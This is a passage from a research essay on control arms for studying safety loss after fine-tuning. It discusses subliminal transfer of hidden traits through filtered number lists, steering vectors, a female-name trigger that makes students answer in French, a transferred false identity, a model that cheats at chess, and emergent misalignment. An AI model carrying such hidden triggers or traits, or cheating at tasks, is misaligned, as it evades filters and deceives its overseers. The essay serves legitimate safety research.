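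Another experiment shows why the control matters. They trained a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, writing each output as four numbers separated by commas. They then trained a student on the teacher's comma-separated lists of words and some Alpaca answers. When the student learned from sampled tokens, its predictions were no better than guessing the average, but all its answers had the right format, compared with only 0.1% of the starting model's.

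Dubiński and colleagues attribute the improved format to subliminal learning, based on a comparison with the starting model. But nearly all the training examples were comma-separated lists. A control model fine-tuned on its own outputs would have trained on similar lists and might have learned the format just as well.

### What does a random-number control add?

The unaltered model also has biases when it generates numbers, such as producing some more often than others. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) therefore uses a "model-free" control dataset as well as the usual one. For each prompt, a random number generator drew ten integers between 0 and 999, all equally likely.

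Lists of random numbers have the same general format as the teacher's lists but contain no model's habits. If training on random numbers changes a student in the same way as training on its own numbers, the likely cause is the narrow format or the training procedure. If the changes differ, the starting model's habits with numbers must contribute. The starting model's own numbers might also carry a hidden trait, which random numbers can't.

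Random numbers can't replace the model's own outputs as the control. To predict random numbers well, a model has to lose its bias toward particular numbers, so training pushes it in a consistent direction. Tang and colleagues therefore measured trait transfer relative to students trained on numbers generated by an unaltered model.

The own-output control separated the trait from general damage. Training Pythia-160M, a small model without instruction tuning, for more epochs could strengthen the students' preference for the teacher's animal, but it also made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Students trained on the model's own outputs got worse by a similar amount without acquiring the preference.

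In another experiment, Tang and colleagues tried to find out where the preference was hidden. They counted how often each number came first in the altered teacher's lists, then replaced every number in the unaltered model's lists with a random draw that followed those frequencies. The new numbers were unrelated to the prompt or to each other, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models. In four larger OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%.

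Transfer also depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers kept the frequencies equally uneven but assigned them to different numbers, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. In these small models, much of the hidden signal was the teacher's preference for particular numbers.

### How can numbers carry a preference?

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between a model's activations with and without a prompt such as "You love cats". As a student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in a similar direction.

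The vector seems to cause the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference went away.

On this account, the same vector makes the model mention cats in conversation and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A filter can remove the mentions of cats but not the changes in the numbers. Learning the vector helps the student predict those numbers and also gives it the preference for cats.

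This also explains why the own-output arm doesn't acquire the trait. The unaltered teacher has no added vector, so the expected training signal is close to zero. The activations of students trained on its outputs had a similarity of about 0.1 to the altered teacher's vector, where 1 would mean the same direction. Data from an altered teacher push the student weakly but consistently in one direction.

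The account doesn't cover every case. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On lists where the letter appeared 11 to 15 times, more often than in the teacher's training, the vector scored 0.0% and the student 11.1%. The student must have learned something that a single vector can't reproduce.

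Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on how the student is trained. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a preference passed to the student under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning, but only when they replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. So even if two fully fine-tuned students show no difference, later training with LoRA on the same data could still pass on a trait.

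### When the teacher and student are different models

The vector account predicts weak transfer between different models, because the vector for liking cats affects each model's numbers differently. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on answers by the letter-counting Qwen teacher, it counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% after training on the unaltered Qwen's answers and 9.8% before fine-tuning. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

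In this experiment, the control was Nemotron trained on answers from an unaltered Qwen rather than on its own answers. This is the right baseline for detecting a hidden trait. Dong and colleagues found that text from an unaltered model of another family can already change a student's behaviour. If the researchers had compared the student only with Nemotron trained on its own answers, they could have mistaken ordinary differences between Qwen and Nemotron for the effect of altering Qwen.

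Other experiments have found transfer between different models. Tang and colleagues counted a run as positive only if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student for that pair of models did. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo models. In the positive runs, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 2.5 points between Pythia and OLMo.

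Dong and colleagues also transferred a false identity from Qwen to Gemma. They told the Qwen teacher in a system prompt that it was another model, such as GPT, and removed every mention of that name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, the Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

So the Nemotron result doesn't prove that hidden traits never pass between unrelated models. In a typical study of safety degradation, such traits could contribute to the damage from training on another model's answers, though their effect would probably be weaker than in experiments with an altered copy of the same model. The gap between the own-output and other-source arms would include any such effect.

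### Traits that both arms share

The comparison can't detect a trait that the starting model already has, because both students begin with it and it cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

In the chess experiment, for example, Qwen3.6-27B sometimes cheated before any of the training, and some of the control students cheated too. Subtracting the control students' cheating rate removes this existing tendency, which helps measure the effect of the altered teacher. But the difference between the students can't show why the original model cheated, or whether it had other bad habits.

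The same problem could make an unsafe model look stable. Suppose researchers unknowingly started with a model as compromised as the most altered Qwen teacher, which gave unsafe replies to 92% of the test prompts. After training on its own answers, we would expect the model to stay near 92%, so the change would be close to zero, as it would be for a model that stayed safe. The researchers would notice the problem in this case if they looked at the starting score, so they should always report the starting score alongside the change.

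The starting score only helps if the test brings out the trait. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and then trained students on number sequences it generated. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with familiar female names, but on none of the prompts with male names or no name. If a starting model already had a hidden trigger like this, its own answers could help preserve the behaviour during training. A test without the trigger would give normal scores for the starting model and both students.

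## Which further comparisons separate what this control leaves mixed?

Researchers can test most of the explanations that the own-output control leaves open by training another copy of the model with one change from an existing arm. The table lists a comparison of this kind for each explanation.

| Rival explanation | Comparison that tests it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Another writer's text simply moves the model further | Compare the arms at equal weight change or equal KL divergence, or add random updates of equal size | The gap shrinks at equal distance, or random updates do as much harm |
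| The optimizer or weight decay changes the model whatever the data | Train a copy to match the starting model's full token probabilities | That copy changes too |
| The wording does the harm, not the content | Have the starting model reword the other source's answers | Rewording removes most of the damage |
| The teacher passes on hidden traits | Compare altered teachers that share the student's base model with altered teachers that don't | The damage is much greater with a shared base model |
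| Some of the answers are harmful | Train on harmless answers to the same prompts | The harmless answers leave the model safe |
| The result is peculiar to the prompts | Repeat both arms on a second set of prompts | The gap changes size or sign |

Earlier studies have made some of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues had the model reword reference answers, and Fraser and colleagues ran both arms on two sets of questions. In work on hidden traits, lists of random numbers help separate the effect of a narrow format from the effect of a model's habits.

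Training on the model's full output probabilities is a good test of weight decay but only a partial test of the optimizer, because it leaves out the sampling noise that Adam amplifies. To find out how much that amplification matters, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the model's own sampled outputs with a different optimizer, such as plain gradient descent.

### Does the text only move the model further?

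The other-source arm might lose more safety only because its weights move further in the same number of steps.

One check is to save copies of both arms throughout training and compare them at equal distance from the starting model instead of at equal steps. In the invented example used earlier, the rate was 5% for the starting model, 9% for the own-output arm and 33% for the other-source arm. Suppose the own-output arm ends at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the starting model. If the other-source arm had a rate of 11% when it passed 0.02 nats, the gap between the arms shrinks from 24 points to 2 at equal distance. If it already had a rate of 30% at that point, distance explains little, and the direction of the change must matter.

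The KL divergence should be measured on ordinary prompts that neither arm trained on. Measuring it on harmful requests would be nearly circular, because if a model has stopped refusing those requests, its outputs on them have necessarily changed a lot.

The other check replaces the training signal with noise of the same size. Xu did this in a small experiment on a preference for owls. Xu trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with LoRA and AdamW, and for eight updates the gradients came from number lists written by a teacher model with that preference. One control run randomly flipped the signs of those gradients, and another replaced them with random noise. Both controls kept the overall gradient size the same as with the teacher's data.

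| Source of the eight updates | Chat | Plain text | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl-loving teacher | +0.068 | −0.255 | +0.534 |
| Teacher's gradients with random signs | +0.063 | −0.281 | +0.380 |
| Random gradients | +0.082 | −0.283 | +0.389 |

Each column shows the trained model's log-probability for the target word minus its log-probability for a reference word. The test prompt is a chat message, plain text or a continuation of numbers, depending on the column.

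In the chat and plain-text columns, noise had about the same effect as the teacher. Without the two controls, a researcher could have attributed the preference to the owl data, even though random gradients produced it just as well. The teacher's effect is clearly larger only in the last column, where the difference of about 0.15 makes the odds of the target word about 16% higher.

Even that gap is uncertain. Xu gives one figure for each condition, with no interval across seeds, and calls the comparison descriptive. When Xu continued the owl run and measured it at five points, the reading in the numbers column varied between 0.309 and 0.651, a spread more than twice the size of the 0.15 gap.

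Matching the gradients doesn't ensure that the weights move the same distance. Random noise spreads evenly over all the weights, so after Adam's rescaling it can move weights that normally have small gradients much further than real data would. A fair comparison needs to match the change in the weights after the optimizer has acted.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure the distance a model's weights move. In a separate comparison of LoRA with other ways of training, Xu matched the sum of the lengths of all the steps. That sum would be misleading here, because a copy trained on its own answers may move back and forth and end close to where it began, even if its steps add up to as much as those of a copy trained on answers from another source. The straight-line distance from the starting weights avoids this problem.

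A random-update arm may itself make a safety-trained model less safe. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently made attacks on it more successful. But *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* found that larger models tolerate random changes better, and analysed the worst directions separately. In a large model, a harmless random-update arm would therefore show only that most directions are safe at that distance. Fine-tuning on another writer's text could still move the weights in one of the few unsafe directions.

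### Are the answers themselves harmful?

If a dataset from another source contains some harmful answers, a model trained on it may become less safe because of the content of those answers. Researchers can test this by training another copy of the model on harmless answers to the same prompts.

The largest set of such controls comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For each combination of model and dataset, they also trained a control copy on good answers with the same settings, making 104 controls in all. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the controls used exactly the same prompts.

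They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including dangerous content, deception and discrimination. Some behaviours were already common before training and had less room to increase, so they scaled each change by the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here r is the share of scored replies that show the behaviour. A rise in r from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, and no change gives 0.

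The copies trained on bad answers had a mean shift of 0.233, compared with −0.023 for the controls (standard deviation 0.063). So with these settings, training on the same subjects and prompts caused broad misalignment only when the answers were bad.

Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is the only control that doesn't share its counterpart's prompts, and Domingues and colleagues accept that training on code in general may explain part of the shift. But the mismatched prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the other seven models trained on the same secure code and stayed at or below 0.090. Ministral was also the model that changed most after training on the bad answers. Each copy had only one seed, so an unlucky training run could also explain the result.

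The near-zero mean also hides changes in opposite directions. On average, the controls became less deceptive (−0.114) but slightly more prone to false statements (+0.029).

All eight models trained on the same control answers, so nearly all of them learned from text they had not generated. Even so, dangerous content hardly changed (−0.016). This seems to conflict with the studies in which harmless text weakened refusals, though the training here was mild, using LoRA for one epoch at half the learning rate Fraser and colleagues used.

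A matched harmless arm doesn't replace the own-output arm, because it combines the effect of updating the model with the effect of another writer's text. With both arms, the total change splits into three parts:

$$H_{\text{harmful}} - H_{\text{start}} = (H_{\text{own}} - H_{\text{start}}) + (H_{\text{harmless}} - H_{\text{own}}) + (H_{\text{harmful}} - H_{\text{harmless}})$$

The benchmark measures the last bracket and the sum of the first two.

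### How neutral is a harmless baseline?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why the first two brackets matter. Disposition drift means changes in a model's stable tendencies. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to 6,000 medical questions, with one copy of each model trained only on correct answers and another only on subtly harmful ones. Kaplan used the copy trained on correct answers as the baseline, so that the effect of fine-tuning itself would not count as an effect of harmful advice.

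Qwen refused 87.1% of harmful requests before training, 78.6% after training on correct advice (the baseline) and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. The drop after training on correct advice was about a third of the drop after training on harmful advice.

The test had only 35 questions, and Kaplan treats the fall from 87% to 79% as within the noise. But with Qwen's reasoning switched off, the refusal rate of the copy trained on correct advice was 31 percentage points lower than the original's. For Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase, it was 19 points lower. By Kaplan's estimates of precision, these falls are about 3.7 and 2.7 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan did not plan these comparisons in advance and labels them exploratory.

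Kaplan didn't fine-tune the model on its own answers to the same 6,000 questions. That comparison would show how much of the 31 points comes from updating the model and how much comes from training on someone else's medical answers.

In the same experiments, a reasoning model trained on 75% harmful advice was tested on whether it declines extra resources or power. It scored 1.2 points below the baseline with reasoning on and 30.4 points below with reasoning off. An own-output arm and an other-source arm could therefore look equally safe with reasoning on, even if their weights had changed very differently.

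Harmless answers also have to match the harmful ones in style. In Kaplan's second dataset, which contained financial advice, one model wrote the prudent answers, while a different model had written the risky ones. Kaplan matched their length and tone but notes that other differences may remain. Part of an apparent effect of content could therefore come from differences in how the two models write.

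### What if the effects don't add up?

The subtraction behind the own-output control fails if updating the model changes what the other writer's text does to it.

Suppose a model keeps refusing until its weights have moved 10 units in some harmful direction. The training procedure moves them 4 units, and another writer's text moves them 7 more. The own-output arm stops at 4 units, and its harmfulness rate stays at 5%. The other-source arm reaches 11 units, which is past the threshold, and its harmfulness rate rises to 60%. Subtracting one rate from the other attributes all 55 points to the text, but the text's 7 units would not have crossed the threshold without the 4 from the training procedure.

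Such thresholds may exist. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights in which random changes leave the model safe. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety collapses almost at once when the weights cross the edge of a basin, and one large step can cross it where many small ones might not.

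The Gemma runs by Budathoki and colleagues, with the chat template on for the student, the teacher, both or neither, provide a measured example of two effects that don't add. Their harmfulness rates let us calculate the interaction, which is the part of the change that neither template causes alone:

$$51.4 - 18.3 - 16.9 + 19.2 = 35.4$$

We calculate the interaction from the rates with both templates, with only the student's, with only the teacher's and with neither. Compared with using neither, using both raised the rate by 32.2 points, while using only the student's lowered it by 0.9 and using only the teacher's lowered it by 2.3. The interaction is therefore larger than the whole increase, and how much we attribute to each template depends on the order in which we add them. If we add the student's first, the teacher's accounts for a rise of 33.1 points, but if we add the teacher's first,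 the student's accounts for a rise of 34.5.

The order of training can also matter. In another of Xu's experiments, the same eight updates on owl data led to a weaker preference for owls, a stronger one or almost no change (−0.658, +0.658 and +0.008), depending on which eight updates came next. Xu designed two of these continuations to have opposite effects, so ordinary training would probably show smaller contrasts.

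Effects can also fail to add up simply because they are measured as rates. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.90, and that updating the model lowers the logit of refusal by 1 and using another writer's text lowers it by 1 more. The harmfulness rate rises from 10% to 23% in the own-output arm and to 45% in the other-source arm. The first cause adds 13 points and the second adds 22, although they are equally strong on the logit scale. Reporting the results on that scale too would reveal this.

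### What would a dose series show?

Researchers can look for a threshold by mixing the two datasets. They replace 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the model's own answers with answers from the other source, keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed. If each replaced answer does the same amount of harm, the harmfulness rates lie on a straight line between the two arms. A threshold would appear as a flat stretch followed by a jump.

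Kaplan ran a series like this with correct and harmful medical advice. Each larger dose contained all the harmful answers in the smaller ones, so the doses didn't differ by chance in which answers they included. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen's score on the resources-and-power test fell below that of the copy with no harmful advice. The straight-line columns show the fall we would expect if every harmful answer had the same effect.

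| Harmful share | Reasoning off | Straight line | Reasoning on | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 21.5 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 75% | 30.4 | 32.2 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 36.1 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 100% | 42.9 | 42.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

With reasoning off, the score falls fairly close to the line, departing from it by at most 6.5 points. At the 25% dose, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. With reasoning on, the score barely changes up to the 75% dose and then drops.

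The step between 75% and 90% comes from the way reasoning turns the trained weights into answers. Both sets of figures come from the same weights, so the step doesn't mean that training suddenly changed the model in that range. Part of the step may be a ceiling effect, because reasoning puts every copy near the top of the scale, but Kaplan argues that a ceiling can't account for most of a 30-point difference. A study with only the two end points would have found a modest 12-point effect and no sign of a threshold.

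Results from a series that mixes a model's own answers with another writer's would be slightly harder to interpret. Training on its own answers pulls the model back toward its starting behaviour, so a flat stretch in the results could mean either that the damage hasn't reached a threshold or that those answers are repairing it.

Training in two stages would help to test whether drift from training on its own answers makes a model lose safety more easily in later training. One copy trains on its own answers and then, with a fresh optimizer, on the other source's answers. A second copy trains only on the other source's answers. If the drift has this effect, the first copy should become less safe after fewer steps on the other source's answers than the second copy.

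### How many prompts and how many seeds?

Suppose two arms both have a harmfulness rate near 0.75 on 440 test prompts. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{440}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 8 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 3,300 prompts per arm. Because both arms answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt can improve on this. If the two arms' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 2 points.

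The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Kaplan's main tests used six wordings of each question, and the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, 440 such prompts would give about as much information as 147 independent ones.

All of this describes only the two copies that the researchers happened to train. Another run with a different seed produces a different copy, and its rate may differ by more than the prompts alone would explain, as Fraser and colleagues found. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and each arm has k seeds, the standard error becomes

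$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}\right)}$$

where n is the number of prompts. The table assumes that σ is 3 percentage points.

| Seeds per arm | Prompts | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 5.2 | 14 |
| 1 | 4,400 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 440 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 10 | 440 | 1.6 | 5 |

Ten times as many prompts barely help, because they measure the same two copies more precisely and add no information about what the next training run would do. Five seeds more than halve the error with half as many replies. (With so few seeds, the true detectable differences are a little larger than the table suggests, because σ itself is uncertain.)

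Seeds are therefore the unit of replication when a claim is about a training method rather than one trained copy. In one experiment, all 64 test prompts showed an effect in the same direction, but Xu reports them as repeated measurements, not as 64 confirmations. In another, on a preference for the colour blue, six of seven seeds showed the expected pattern and the seventh reversed it. A researcher who had trained only the seventh copy would have drawn the opposite conclusion, however many prompts it answered.

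By contrast, Domingues and colleagues could run only one seed for each copy. Their narrow 95% interval for Ministral's overall score, 0.560 to 0.569, reflects only the choice of test questions, and they point out that the true uncertainty is larger.

A sign test gives a rough minimum for the number of paired seeds. If the two arms were equal, the other-source arm would still come out worse in every pair one time in eight with three seeds, and about 3% of the time with five.

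### A short protocol

The following should stay the same in every arm:

- the training prompts and the number of steps;
- the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, numerical precision and chat template, with a fresh optimizer at the start;
- the harmful requests, the judge and the sampling settings used for testing;
- the server, if possible, since Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances.

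Researchers should then vary one thing at a time, starting with the seed. They should use at least five seeds per arm and draw a new sample of the model's own answers for each. After that, they should vary the share of answers from the other source, try a second set of prompts and, for a reasoning model, compare results with reasoning on and off.

A report of the results should include:

- the starting model's rate and the rate of every run, not only the averages;
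- the difference between the arms, with an interval based on seeds and the smallest difference the study could have detected;
- how far each copy moved, both in its weights and in KL divergence on ordinary prompts;
- the difference between two tests of the same copy, which shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed;
- the number of test replies that were cut off or missing. Kaplan's Qwen copy trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, and discarding such replies seems to have hidden part of the drift;
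- which comparisons the researchers chose before they saw the data.

Few groups can run every arm in the first table with five seeds each. Running five seeds of the starting comparison (the model's own answers against the other source's) is more useful than running one seed of every arm, because further arms can't explain a gap that might be noise.
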